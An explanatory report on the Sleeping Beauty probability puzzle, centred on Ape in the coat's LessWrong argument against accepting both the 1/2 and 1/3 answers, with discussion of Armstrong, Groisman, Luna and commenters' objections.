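# Ape in the coat's case against two valid answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem

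## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the case that both answers are right

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and epistemology. A woman wakes during an experiment without knowing what day it is or whether she has woken before, and must say how confident she is that a certain coin landed Heads. The philosopher Adam Elga brought the problem to wide notice in 2000. By 2017 it had produced a hundred or so articles, according to the mathematician Peter Winkler in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*. Most people who write about it defend one of two answers, 1/2 or 1/3. Some hold that both are correct, each as the answer to a different question. Ape in the coat, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, argues against this last view, pluralism for short, in *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, published in February 2024. The post holds that at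 least one side must be wrong.

### The experiment and its terms

On Sunday night the experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. They don't tell her what day it is, and she can't tell a Monday awakening from a Tuesday one. Each time she wakes, they ask for her credence that the coin landed Heads. Beauty knows these rules in advance.

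A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means complete certainty that a claim is true, 0 means complete certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means neutrality between the two (Peterson 2019, *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*).

A halfer says that Beauty's credence in Heads on waking should be 1/2. The usual reason is that her credence was 1/2 on Sunday and she learns nothing new when she wakes, since she already knew she would wake at least once whatever the coin did. A thirder says that it should be 1/3. On waking, Beauty might be in any of three situations (Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, Tuesday after Tails), and she cannot tell them apart. If she spreads her credence evenly over them, her credence in Heads is 1/3.

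Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in Heads should be if someone then tells her that it is Monday. Those who follow the philosopher David Lewis say it should rise to 2/3, because the news rules out the possibility that the coin landed Tails and it is Tuesday. Double halfers say it should stay at 1/2, and Ape in the coat agrees. Thirders also say it should be 1/2, up from 1/3.

In probability theory, the sample space of a trial is the set of its possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs on each run. For a single throw of a die, it has six members. An event is a set of these outcomes. For example, "the die shows more than four" is the event that contains five and six. To apply either definition, we have to know what counts as one run of the trial. This is clear for a die, but in the Sleeping Beauty problem one run could be the whole experiment from Sunday to Wednesday or a single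 awakening.

### Two counts of the same coin

If the experimenters run the experiment 1,000 times, the coin lands Heads in about 500 runs and Tails in about 500. Each Heads run has one awakening and each Tails run has two, so about 500 awakenings follow Heads and about 1,000 follow Tails. The share of experiments in which the coin lands Heads is therefore about 500 of 1,000, or 1/2, which this report calls the per-experiment count. The share of awakenings that follow Heads is about 500 of 1,500, or 1/3, which it calls the per-awakening count.

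Nobody in the dispute denies either figure. For an earlier post, *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, Ape in the coat simulated 100,000 runs, got 0.50167 when counting by experiment and a different answer when counting by day, and called the result "completely unsurprising". The two sides disagree about which count a credence should match. Thirders count awakenings, because Beauty answers the question on an awakening. According to Winkler, halfers reply that one should count coin flips, and that asking Beauty twice after Tails doesn't affect the result of a fair coin.

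Winkler, who is not a pluralist himself, makes an observation that helps the pluralist. The halfers' reply sounds good when the question is about the coin, but it sounds weaker when the experimenters ask Beauty how confident she is that today is Tuesday. A halfer answers 1/4 and a thirder 1/3. Winkler thinks it is more natural to count awakenings when the question is about the awakening. So the appeal of each way of counting seems to depend on the question, roughly as a pluralist would predict.

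Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that the same choice arises if we speak only of degrees of belief and leave frequencies aside. A well-calibrated person who gives a claim a credence of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, which could mean half of the occasions on which she gives an estimate or half of the trials. The two are the same for ordinary estimates, but they differ for Beauty because she gives two estimates in a Tails trial and one in a Heads trial.

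### Armstrong's questions about proportions

Armstrong, then at Oxford, has since given what is probably the most careful statement of pluralism. It covers anthropic probability in general, meaning probability in cases where the number of observers depends on the thing one is uncertain about. In *Anthropics* (2021), he claims that each theory of anthropic probability correctly answers a different specific question about proportions.

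He starts with an uncontroversial case. You drive into a dark tunnel that sends you into either the left or the right lane, and the radio announces that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. The probability that you are in the left lane is 1%, which you can work out in more than one way. You can ask what proportion of all the drivers who might be in such a tunnel are in the left lane. Or you can find the proportion of observers in each possible world who are in the left lane and the proportion who are in the tunnel at all, average each over the worlds, and divide the first average by the second. Both methods give 1% because every world that contains such a tunnel has one left-lane driver for every 100 drivers in the tunnel, and averaging doesn't change a ratio that is the same in all of them.

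In Armstrong's version, a fair coin decides how many people exist. Heads creates one person in the tunnel and Tails creates 99. If Tails creates two people instead, the numbers match those in the Sleeping Beauty problem. You wake in the tunnel and wonder how the coin landed.

The proportion of potential observers who are in a Heads world is 1/3, because each Heads world contains one person and is matched by an equally likely Tails world containing two. The average proportion across worlds is 1/2, because the proportion is 1 in the Heads world and 0 in the Tails world. If there were 99 people after Tails, the first answer would fall to 1% and the second would stay at 1/2. Unlike in the lanes case, the proportion here varies between worlds, so it matters whether one gives equal weight to people or to worlds.

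The first way of counting, used by thirders, is called the self-indication assumption. Under it, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who might exist. The second, used by halfers, is called the self-sampling assumption. Under it, you first settle the probabilities of the worlds, then treat yourself as a random draw only from the observers within a world.

The answer to the halfer's question depends on who counts as an observer, as Armstrong acknowledges. If each world also contains M people outside the tunnel who count as observers, the share of observers in the tunnel is 1/(M + 1) in the Heads world and 2/(M + 2) in the Tails world. The answer is the Heads share divided by the sum of the two shares, or (M + 2)/(3M + 4). This is 1/2 with no outsiders, 3/7 with one and about 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as M grows. Critics of the self-sampling assumption regard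 this as a defect, because the number seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of whom to include (the "reference class"). Armstrong instead argues that changing the reference class changes the question, so one should expect a different answer.

Armstrong thinks the same idea explains why the dispute lasts. In everyday cases all these questions have the same answer, so nobody has to learn which of them "probability" meant. When the answers differ, each question still feels like the natural extension of the ordinary concept, so people who have extended it one way think the other side is mistaken. If someone insists on the real anthropic probability of a claim, Armstrong's reply is "tell me what you mean by probability", and once they do, he will give the number.

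Applying all this to Beauty takes one more step, because her two awakenings after Tails happen to one woman, whereas the coin in the tunnel creates separate people. Armstrong treats the two problems as variants of each other. A pluralist about Beauty who follows him has to accept that they are variants or argue from the two counts alone.

### From decisions to several probabilities

Armstrong did not always think that anthropic probabilities existed. His 2017 paper begins with three claims that seem right but cannot all be true: that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, that it should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, and that she should revise her credences by the standard rule. Other writers reject one of the three. Armstrong concluded that probability was the wrong tool for such cases and that we should look for the correct decision instead.

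The result was anthropic decision theory. In its simplest application, Beauty considers on Sunday how she would want her later selves to act, given that they will be unable to tell their situations apart and so will all choose alike. To work this out, she needs the ordinary probability of the coin landing Heads and a clear account of what she values, but not a credence in Heads on waking.

Whether Beauty acts like a thirder or a halfer depends on her values. If she adds up the welfare of all her copies, treating each awakening as a separate person, her choice after Tails affects two people, so she gives the Tails world double weight and acts like a thirder. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, averaging cancels the doubling, so she gives both worlds equal weight and acts like a halfer. If she cares only about a single outside cause, she acts like a thirder, because two contributions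 help the cause twice as much as one.

Armstrong found that a selfish Beauty could choose as either a thirder or a halfer would, depending on how she identifies herself. If she identifies with one particular body, and places no value on a Heads world in which a different but identical woman exists in her place, she chooses as a thirder would. If she values whichever woman exists after Heads, because that woman's mind is the same as hers, she chooses as a halfer would. The usual statement of the problem does not specify what Beauty values. As Armstrong remarks, it is not obvious that the Monday Beauty would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three.

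At this stage Armstrong believed in anthropic decisions but not in anthropic probabilities, because there is a single right decision once the values are fixed, while the arguments about probability are never settled. He withdrew that conclusion in January 2019. His *Anthropic probabilities* (2019) argues that the probabilities had always existed but answered several different questions, and that decision theory had looked better because it picks out the relevant question implicitly. Someone who cares about the average does best by working out which universe she is in, and someone who cares about the total does best by working out where most of her copies are. Which question is relevant depends on her values, and each question has its own correct probability. Armstrong now said that anthropic probabilities do exist and that "different anthropic probabilities are answering different anthropic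 questions".

The post describes a long series of universes, half of them small, with one copy of you each, and half large, with ω copies each. The proportion of your copies in large universes tends to ω/(1 + ω), and the proportion of universes that are large tends to 1/2. If ω = 2 and small universes correspond to Heads, the proportion for Heads is 1/3 when counting copies and 1/2 when counting universes.

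Pluralism need not stop at two answers, because there is a third question: what proportion of the universes that contain an exact copy of you are small rather than large? If every copy watches a string of random bits, copies that began exactly alike gradually become different, and the answer changes over time. Before any bits appear, the proportion is 1/2. After one bit, a small universe has a 1/2 chance of containing someone who saw what you saw, and a large one with two copies has a 3/4 chance, so the proportion is 2/5. It falls towards 1/3 as more bits appear. This fall is predictable, which breaks the rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Armstrong still regards the question as well posed, taking "exact copies of me" to refer to different people at different times. He finds a similar instability in the thirder's question when the number of copies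 changes over time.

Armstrong acknowledges at the end of the 2019 post that none of the anthropic questions is a simple, stable one that matches what people intuitively mean by anthropic probability. So a halfer or thirder may well accept all of his proportions and still want to know which of them, if any, is Beauty's degree of belief that the coin landed Heads.

### Other pluralists

Winkler uses "dualists" for people who think either answer could be correct, depending on interpretation or phrasing, and "objectors" for those who think the problem has no correct answer because it can't be well posed. The people he lists as saying that both sides are right include Jacob Ross, who arrives at what he calls a rational dilemma, and Berry Groisman, whose 2008 paper replaces Beauty with a box of coloured balls. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues find support for both answers and every value between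 them, depending on whether Beauty's total knowledge is exactly the same on both days.

A 2016 column in Quanta Magazine likened the Sleeping Beauty problem to the Necker cube, a flat drawing that can be seen as a solid in either of two equally valid orientations. Two months later, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016), Pradeep Mutalik agreed with Groisman that two readings of the problem are consistent with standard probability theory, but thought this did not explain why halfers and thirders are each so sure that only one side can be right. He argued that they interpret the words "landed heads" differently without noticing. In Winkler's summary, one reading is about the coin associated with this experiment and the other is about the coin associated with this awakening.

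Winkler doubts that most mathematicians would accept this, because it gives equivalent events different probabilities. The doubt is serious because there is only one coin when Beauty wakes. The coin of this experiment shows Heads exactly when the coin of this awakening does, so it is hard to see how she could rationally be more confident of one than of the other. Armstrong's version is less vulnerable to this objection, since he can say that there is one event and that people are taking two different proportions of it. But then he has to explain why a proportion of potential observers, or an average over worlds, should count as the probability of that event.

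## What the post argues against accepting both answers

*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty* describes pluralism sympathetically and accepts that different scoring rules (ways of counting Beauty's right and wrong guesses) give different numbers. In *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, the first post in the same series, Ape in the coat even said that the two sides are "just using different definitions" and would take the same bets, as long as thirders don't claim to predict the toss better than chance. The later post, from February 2024, argues that something is still in dispute.

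### Why the author wants a single answer

According to the post, people read the pluralist explanation, agree with it, and keep their old answer. They accept that the other side is answering a different question, and conclude that their own answer is the correct answer to the original question. Ape in the coat takes this as a sign that pluralism doesn't address the real disagreement.

This is weak evidence. One commenter reported moving from confusion to "it depends on what you are trying to do" and keeping that view. Mutalik also explains the stubbornness in a way that a pluralist can accept. In Quanta Magazine, he imagines that the experimenters mount the coin on a plaque just as it landed and lock it in a safe in Beauty's room. People who picture the toss take the question to be about how a fair coin falls, and answer 1/2. Those who picture the safe think it is about which side the coin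 shows now, and answer 1/3, because Beauty could be looking at it in any of three situations. Mutalik thinks people settle on one reading before they start to reason. If so, they could easily keep their answer after admitting that the other reading exists.

Ape in the coat next questions whether "probability" can be ambiguous, since it is a mathematical concept with a precise definition. "Sound", by contrast, is a loose word that covers both vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing. Distinguishing the two resolves the old puzzle of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it.

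Andrey Kolmogorov's standard definition of probability requires a sample space and a function that gives each event a number. No number may be below 0, the whole space must get 1, and an event made up of mutually exclusive parts must get the sum of their numbers. The definition doesn't determine which sample space fits a story told in English. A space containing Heads and Tails, at 1/2 each, meets it, and so does a space containing the three possible awakenings, at 1/3 each. A commenter on the post objected on these grounds that probability theory "does not specify an algorithm of translating english to outcome space". Ape in the coat agreed that this was a problem but answered that mathematics preserves truth, so a paradoxical result is "a very good hint" that we made a wrong assumption in setting up the model.

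That answer is correct but incomplete. A model that gives a fair coin a 9/10 chance of Heads obeys Kolmogorov's axioms and is still wrong, but we can tell because the coin is fair by assumption. The problem includes no rule for weighing the awakenings, and halfers and thirders each accept consequences that the other side finds absurd. They would first have to agree on which results count as paradoxical. Both sides do at least share the axioms. To compare the main competing approaches, Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, describes problems of this kind on a probability space that satisfies them.

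Some people propose to stop asking for Beauty's probability and ask only which bets she should take. Ape in the coat objects that we could then no longer say how likely anything is without first assigning values to the outcomes. Ape in the coat also calls the proposal a "curiosity stopper", meaning a reply that ends an inquiry without answering it, because it hides the mathematical question of whether the per-experiment and per-awakening averages are both valid probabilities for this problem. A commenter replied that if the original problem is undefined, finding this out is progress. Ape in the coat agreed, but thought people had been so eager to invent new mathematics that they had not checked whether they were using ordinary mathematics correctly.

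### Groisman's box of balls

The post traces the view that both answers are valid to Berry Groisman's 2008 paper *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, which replaces Beauty with a machine that tosses a fair coin. The machine puts one green ball in a box if the coin lands Heads and two red balls if it lands Tails. After 1,000 tosses, the box holds about 500 green balls and 1,000 red ones. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2, while the probability that a ball drawn at random from the box is green is 1/3.

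Groisman thinks the dispute comes from treating putting in a green ball and drawing one out as the same event. In his view, a full description of an event must include the experimental setup it belongs to. "The coin landed Heads" has probability 1/2 under the setup of coin tossing. Under what he calls the setup of wakening, it means "this awakening is a Head-awakening" and has probability 1/3.

Groisman takes a side on which of the two questions the experimenters ask. They put the question to Beauty when she wakes, so he says the setup is wakening and her answer should be 1/3. To make this more plausible, he imagines that they wake her on every day of the year after Tails but on only one day after Heads. The choice is then between 1/2 and 1/366, and he thinks 1/2 is much harder to defend. So Groisman does what Ape in the coat complains about, because he accepts that there are two questions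 and still holds that one answer is correct for the question Beauty faces.

Ape in the coat likes the box because it has no observers in it and so turns the puzzle into ordinary probability theory, but makes two criticisms of it. One is that Groisman's two setups are unrelated, since one is tossing the coin, the other is drawing a ball, and neither involves the other. In Beauty's case the toss settles which awakenings happen, and if it lands Heads, the Monday awakening is certain to follow. Groisman shows that two separate procedures can have different probabilities, but gives no compelling reason to think that two events as closely linked as these can too.

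The other criticism is that the machine collects balls from many tosses before anyone draws. Beauty's experiment has only one toss, and nobody picks her current awakening from awakenings collected over many runs, because she can't go to sleep in one week and wake up in an earlier one.

Pooling the balls from several tosses changes the probability of drawing green. After one toss, the box holds either one green ball or two red ones, so the probability is 1/2. After two tosses, it holds two greens a quarter of the time, one green and two reds half the time, and four reds a quarter of the time, so the probability is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/3), or 5/12. It is about 0.35 after ten tosses and approaches 1/3 as the number of tosses increases. A halfer can therefore accept 1/3 for Groisman's full box and still answer 1/2 for Beauty. A commenter on the post similarly pointed out that the self-sampling assumption,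 the halfer's way of counting, also gives about 1/3 if many people with amnesia wake once or twice and the count includes all their awakenings.

The post proposes a variant that a halfer would consider more faithful. The machine tosses the coin once, fills the box, and draws one ball. The ball is green with probability 1/2, and each of the two red balls has a 1/4 chance of being drawn. But thirders will reply that the machine should draw twice after Tails, because Beauty wakes twice. A third of the draws are then green, and half of the runs produce a green ball. These are the per-awakening and per-experiment counts again, and Ape in the coat admits to being "back to square one".

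With one draw, the machine leaves out an awakening that is certain to happen after Tails. It also gives Lewis's answer, which Ape in the coat rejects, instead of the double halfer's. If "Monday" is written on the green ball and on one of the reds, and the machine draws a ball marked "Monday", the probability that it is green is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. With two draws after Tails, both red balls always come out, so only the coin's result is random. The figure of 1/3 is then a share of draws, and the thirder has to explain why Beauty's credence should equal it.

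### Three states or two

Ape in the coat argues that both sides were content with Groisman's original box because it contained both kinds of random sampling. Thirders treat "this awakening" as a random draw from three possible awakenings, while halfers treat it as a random draw from two states, one for each result of the coin. The post calls this difference the crux and says that the disagreement is objective, that it can be stated in terms of probability theory, and that "at least one side inevitably has to be in the wrong".

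The post doesn't give enough support for its last step. If a random process had selected Beauty's awakening, two people who described that process differently could not both be right. But the experimenters randomise only the coin toss, and after Tails both awakenings happen. We add the random selection of an awakening ourselves, to represent Beauty's ignorance of which awakening this is, and the rules of the experiment don't specify how to add it. Probability theory may therefore be unable to settle the disagreement, even though we can state it in probabilistic terms.

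A commenter on the post similarly wrote that there isn't necessarily an objectively correct sampling assumption here. Ape in the coat replied that there might still be one, and that the possibility needed proper exploration. The same commenter later argued that when two entities both exist, sampling between them happens only in the observer's mind, so the choice of assumption is arbitrary in principle but in practice should depend on whose beliefs one cares about getting right. On this view, Beauty should be a thirder if she cares equally about being right on each awakening, and a halfer if she cares equally about being right after each result of the coin, taking the two Tails awakenings together. This is close to Armstrong's view that Beauty's values determine which question is relevant.

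A different commenter doubted that it makes sense to speak of a random awakening, since two of the three happen one after the other and the third rules out both. If you have $100 in a bank account and spend $1, it makes no sense to ask whether you spent the first dollar, because the balance is just a quantity that goes down. Asking which awakening this is could be a similar mistake. If so, both descriptions of the sampling are wrong, which is compatible with "at least one side" but doesn't support either number.

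The crux also doesn't distinguish between kinds of halfer. Lewis and Ape in the coat both answer 1/2 but disagree about what Beauty should think once she learns that it is Monday, so "two states" can't fully describe either view.

The post also doesn't say which side is wrong. It promises a model that will handle betting and memory loss without breaking the basic rules of probability. Two weeks later, *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* argued that a draw like Groisman's belongs to another experiment, in which someone picks one of three awakenings at random and sets the coin to match. It treated the failure of the thirder models as a hint, not a proof, that the answer is 1/2. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* presented Ape in the coat's own model in March 2024. The February post alone shows that Groisman's box doesn't establish pluralism, but not that pluralism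 is false. Ape in the coat didn't expect the post to persuade people by itself, according to a reply to a commenter.

### One coin, two credences

In *Sleeping Beauty*, Laureano Luna defends Groisman's two numbers but explains better than the post does why they didn't end the debate. They face the same difficulty as Mutalik's two readings. Beauty knows that "the coin landed Heads" and "this is a Heads awakening" are true or false together, and most people accept the principle that she should then have the same credence in both. Groisman mentions the link between the claims but doesn't explain how their probabilities can differ. Luna adds that Groisman followed the principle in his later work.

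Luna gives up the principle and holds that, on waking, Beauty should have credence 1/3 that she is in a Heads awakening and 1/2 that the coin landed Heads. The two claims belong to different sample spaces. One contains two possible futures of the world, and the other contains three centred possibilities, which specify when or who one is as well as what the world is like, such as "Tails, and today is Tuesday". If both claims were events in a single space, they would be the same set of outcomes and so have the same probability. Luna argues that the two spaces can't be combined. In a combined space, the probability that it is Monday would be (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2), or 3/4, but in the long run only 2/3 of awakenings happen on a Monday.

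Luna contrasts Beauty with a participant in a two-room experiment. The experimenters toss a fair coin in one room. In the other, they draw a card at random from three, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". They then tell the participant that the coin and the card match. Three of the six equally likely combinations match, and one of those three has Heads, so the participant's credence in Heads should be 1/3. The participant didn't already know that the results would match, and a match is more likely if the coin landed Tails. Beauty's coin was always going to match her awakening, so she learns nothing about the coin from the match. This helps to explain Ape in the coat's complaint that Groisman's setups are disconnected. When there are two separate procedures and we learn that their results agree, our credence in Heads should be 1/3 for both the coin and the card, so we don't need two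 answers.

Halfers and thirders can each respond to the conflict between 3/4 and 2/3 without accepting Luna's solution. A halfer can combine the spaces by giving the three awakenings 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and deny that Beauty's credence in Monday should match the long-run share of Monday awakenings. A thirder can give each awakening 1/3, and deny that her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2. Both models are consistent. Luna matches both long-run shares, but lets Beauty be more confident that the coin landed Heads than that she is in a Heads awakening, even though she knows that neither can be true without the other. Ape in the coat is right to ask a pluralist who assigns two credences in this way what justifies the difference.

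In a 2016 paper that Luna discusses, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues derive the rival answers by ordinary conditioning, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Beauty considers everything she knows at a given time of day, including every ache and pain. She then conditions on the claim that she has exactly this evidence at that time on at least one of her awakenings. The evidence has two chances to occur if the coin lands Tails and one if it lands Heads.

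The result depends on how likely her experiences are to repeat. Suppose the evidence has the same small chance of occurring on each awakening, and let s be the probability that it occurs on Tuesday, given that the coin landed Tails and it occurred on Monday. The probability of Heads is then 1/(3 − s). If Tuesday is certain to repeat Monday exactly, s is 1 and the answer is 1/2. If an exact repeat has no chance, s is 0 and the answer is 1/3. If s is 1/2, the answer is 2/5, the same as in Armstrong's question about exact copies after one random bit.

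Luna objects that Beauty knows she is awake now, not only that someone with her evidence is awake at some point. Luna also finds it strange that halfers would be committed to a view about Beauty's aches and pains. Most halfers would probably say they aren't, since the two days can feel slightly different without giving her any clue about which day it is. But if the model is right, halfers and thirders can both reason correctly and get different answers because they assume different things about her experiences. This isn't quite what a pluralist wants, because s has one value in any given experiment, so the question has one answer.

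### Armstrong's version

The post names Groisman but doesn't mention Armstrong, and its criticisms of the box mostly don't apply to him. Armstrong doesn't need to claim that anyone draws Beauty's awakening from a collection. His two proportions are about the same coin and the same possible worlds, so he has not swapped one procedure for an unrelated one. He uses the long series of universes in *Anthropic probabilities* only to give each proportion a definite value. If asked whether to sample from three states or two, he could say that it depends on which proportion the questioner wants to know.

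The argument from the definition of probability is stronger against Armstrong. Ape in the coat suspects that the two averages are only "probability-looking results". Armstrong can grant that the proportions differ and deny that the word "probability" belongs to only one of them. This position is consistent, and nothing in the post refutes it. But the experimenters ask Beauty for a single credence. If Armstrong says that it depends on what she cares about, he makes her confidence in a plain fact about a coin depend on her values, which few people would accept in an ordinary case.

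Ape in the coat needs a requirement on credences that rules out one of the proportions without assuming the answer. They mention one candidate, the rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. A thirder seems to break it, because Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday and she already knows it will be 1/3 when she wakes. The thirder can reply that the rule is meant for people who keep track of the time, which Beauty can't do.

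## The single model offered in place of two answers

The February post left open which side is wrong. In two sequels, *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* and *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, Ape in the coat argues that the three main models of the problem each describe an experiment other than Sleeping Beauty, and that all three mistakenly treat Beauty's Monday and Tuesday awakenings as alternatives, although both occur after Tails. If that is right, only the per-experiment count of 1/2 is a probability, and pluralism is false.

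### Three models of other experiments

Elga's model has three outcomes (Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, Tails and Tuesday), each with probability 1/3. He argued that if Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two Tails outcomes are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin after the Monday awakening. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as Tails and Monday, which makes all three outcomes equally likely, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, each is 1/3.

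Ape in the coat objects that the coin in this model isn't fair, because Heads has probability 1/3 before Beauty learns anything. Elga himself noticed that Beauty's credence in Heads drops between Sunday and Monday, although she was already certain she would wake on Monday and hasn't yet had the drug. He took this as a new kind of counterexample to the rule that ties today's credence to tomorrow's. Ape in the coat thinks the drop shows that the model fits the same experiment as Groisman's draw, in which a random choice of awakening determines the coin (the "No-Coin-Toss problem"). In that experiment, Beauty wakes only once and can't be sure beforehand that it will be on a Monday, so nothing odd happens to her credences.

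Lewis agreed with Elga that the two Tails awakenings are equally likely, but thought that waking gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. Her credence in Heads therefore stays at 1/2, and each Tails awakening gets 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, even if the experimenters haven't tossed the coin yet. Lewis admitted that this was surprising but accepted it. He compared Beauty to someone who hears from a prophet with an excellent record. He argued that news from the future should sometimes override the known chances, and that Beauty gets news about the future when she learns that she is not now in it.

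Ape in the coat argues that Lewis's 2/3 can be tested and is wrong. In a simulation of 100,000 runs for *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, the coin had landed Heads in 49.958% of the Monday awakenings. Lewis's numbers would be right for a "Single-Awakening problem", in which the experimenters wake Beauty once however the coin lands, and choose the day at random after Tails. This is the same as drawing one ball from the box after a single toss. Monday is then evidence for Heads, because after Tails Beauty might not have been woken on Monday.

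The updating model starts with all four combinations of coin and day, at 1/4 each. When Beauty wakes, she rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, and the other three rise to 1/3 each. This model has a fair coin and gives Beauty a reason to change her credence. But she was always going to wake, so her credence shifts in the same direction in every run, and Ape in the coat objects that nobody should revise a credence on evidence they were certain to get. The model would suit an observer who comes to the laboratory on one random day, because the observer might have found Beauty asleep and so learns something by finding her awake.

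Ape in the coat also says that the reasoning behind the updating model gives the wrong answer in the Single-Awakening problem. That problem also has a fair coin and two days, so striking out one of the four cells should again give 1/3, but the right answer is 1/2. A commenter showed that a careful thirder avoids this error. After Tails in that experiment, Beauty sleeps through one of the two days, so each Tails cell splits into a waking half and a sleeping half of 1/8 each. The waking cases are then 1/4 for Heads and 1/8 + 1/8 for Tails, which makes the probability of Heads 1/2. Ape in the coat answered that this was the calculation for an observer of the experiment. But it also gives the right number for Beauty, so the objection fails against anyone who accounts for when she is asleep.

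Another defence of the updating model is that Tails brings twice as many awakenings, so waking must be twice as likely given Tails as given Heads. Ape in the coat calls this impossible because Beauty is certain to wake after Heads, so the probability of waking after Tails would have to be 2. But a commenter pointed out that "awake" in the updating model means awake today. That has probability 1/2 given Heads, because she sleeps through Tuesday, and probability 1 given Tails, which breaks no axiom of probability. Whether Beauty can use these numbers depends on whether a model of the problem may include a word like "today".

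### The simulation test

Ape in the coat proposes a test that all three models fail. The test involves running the experiment many times and recording the day and how the coin landed at every awakening. Each model then generates its own list. If a model is right, nobody should be able to tell its list from the real one.

Lewis's model fails on frequency alone, because each kind of Tails awakening makes up about a third of the real list but only a quarter of his. The other two models match the frequencies but not the order. In the real list, a Tails Monday is always followed by a Tails Tuesday, but in a list from Elga's model this happens only a third of the time. Ape in the coat concludes that these models treat the awakenings as independent draws, even though Beauty knows they come in a fixed order.

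One commenter suggested thinking of the list as a diary. Beauty writes an entry whenever she wakes, fills in the dates and results after the experiment, and signs up again. The test requires a model to reproduce the sequence of entries, but Elga's model is only about the entry Beauty is writing now, not the next one. Suppose it rains on a third of the days in a month, always in two-day spells. Someone who has lost track of the date and hasn't seen the weather should give rain today a probability of 1/3. Independent draws at 1/3 would not reproduce the spells, but that is no reason to change the probability.

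So a model of one occasion doesn't have to reproduce a sequence. Ape in the coat could reply that it's wrong to treat Beauty's day as random because she forgets on a schedule, whereas the person who lost track of the date did so once. But that argument doesn't follow from the order of the list.

The model that Ape in the coat prefers passes the test because its program is the experiment's program with different names. It adds one entry to a list after Heads and two after Tails. Thirders agree that the experiment works this way, and they can run the same program and note that a third of the entries are Heads. When a commenter raised this, Ape in the coat answered that the list records awakenings, while the outcomes are the two results of the coin. That may be right, but it is what thirders and Ape in the coat disagree about.

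### Two outcomes and no "today"

Ape in the coat's main argument is that the two Tails awakenings can't be separate members of a sample space because they aren't mutually exclusive. In probability theory, Ape in the coat says, two events are mutually exclusive if they can't both happen in the same run of the trial. Happening at different times isn't enough. If you get five dollars the day after a coin lands Heads, the payment and the Heads result are a day apart, but both happen in the same run. Likewise, whenever one Tails awakening occurs, so does the other.

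On this view, the amnesia doesn't make the two Tails awakenings alternatives either. Beauty forgets the first awakening but remembers the rules, so she knows that a Tails Monday leads to a Tails Tuesday. If she knew only that there were three awakenings she couldn't tell apart, Elga's model would describe her ignorance correctly.

The resulting model has two outcomes, each with probability 1/2: Heads with a Monday awakening, and Tails with awakenings on both days. A Monday awakening therefore has probability 1, and a Tuesday awakening has probability 1/2. On waking, Beauty learns only that she wakes at least once, which she already knew, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if she learns that a Monday awakening occurs, because she already knew that too.

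The model also avoids a difficulty for double halfers. If the coin lands Heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so "Heads and Monday" has the same probability as Heads, 1/2. Double halfers hold that the probability of Heads given Monday is also 1/2, which requires Monday to have probability 1. If the days exclude each other, Tuesday then has probability 0, and Beauty must be certain that it isn't Tuesday. Some philosophers accept this. Ape in the coat lets both days occur in one run, so Monday can have probability 1 without Tuesday having probability 0. Elga's proof fails in this model because its last step adds three probabilities, two of which belong to the same outcome.

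A drawback of the model is that "today is Monday" is no longer an event and has no probability. Ape in the coat (2024) explains why in *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem*. If "today" means the one day that has an awakening, there is no such day in half of all runs, because after Tails both days have one. If "today" means at least one of the days, "today is Monday" is true in every run. If it means the present moment, the sentence is true at one awakening in a Tails run and false at the other, so the run doesn't settle whether it is true.

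Commenters found this hard to accept. One imagined that a friend with a stopped watch phones Beauty during the experiment to ask what day it is. The commenter argued that when she wonders about it aloud, the question has an answer, and an experimenter in the room knows it. Ape in the coat replied that there is no single moment at which she wonders, because after Tails she does so twice, and the answer changes. On this view, even if the experimenters woke Beauty on both days without tossing a coin, she couldn't say how likely it was to be Monday, though most people would say 1/2.

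### Can one occasion be a trial?

JBlack, a commenter on *Semantic Disagreement of Sleeping Beauty Problem*, denies that a model has to give up "it is Monday" as an event. Whenever the experimenters ask Beauty for her credence, it is exactly one of Monday or Tuesday, and the coin shows exactly one of Heads or Tails. The four pairs of day and coin therefore form a sample space, in which "it is Monday" is an ordinary event. Assigning probability 0 to Heads and Tuesday, and any probabilities that add up to 1 to the other three pairs, satisfies the probability axioms.

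Ape in the coat agreed that such a space exists but denied that it fits this problem. On this view, a trial is a whole run of the experiment and must have exactly one outcome, but after Tails two of JBlack's pairs would occur. JBlack's space would suit an experiment with one awakening per run.

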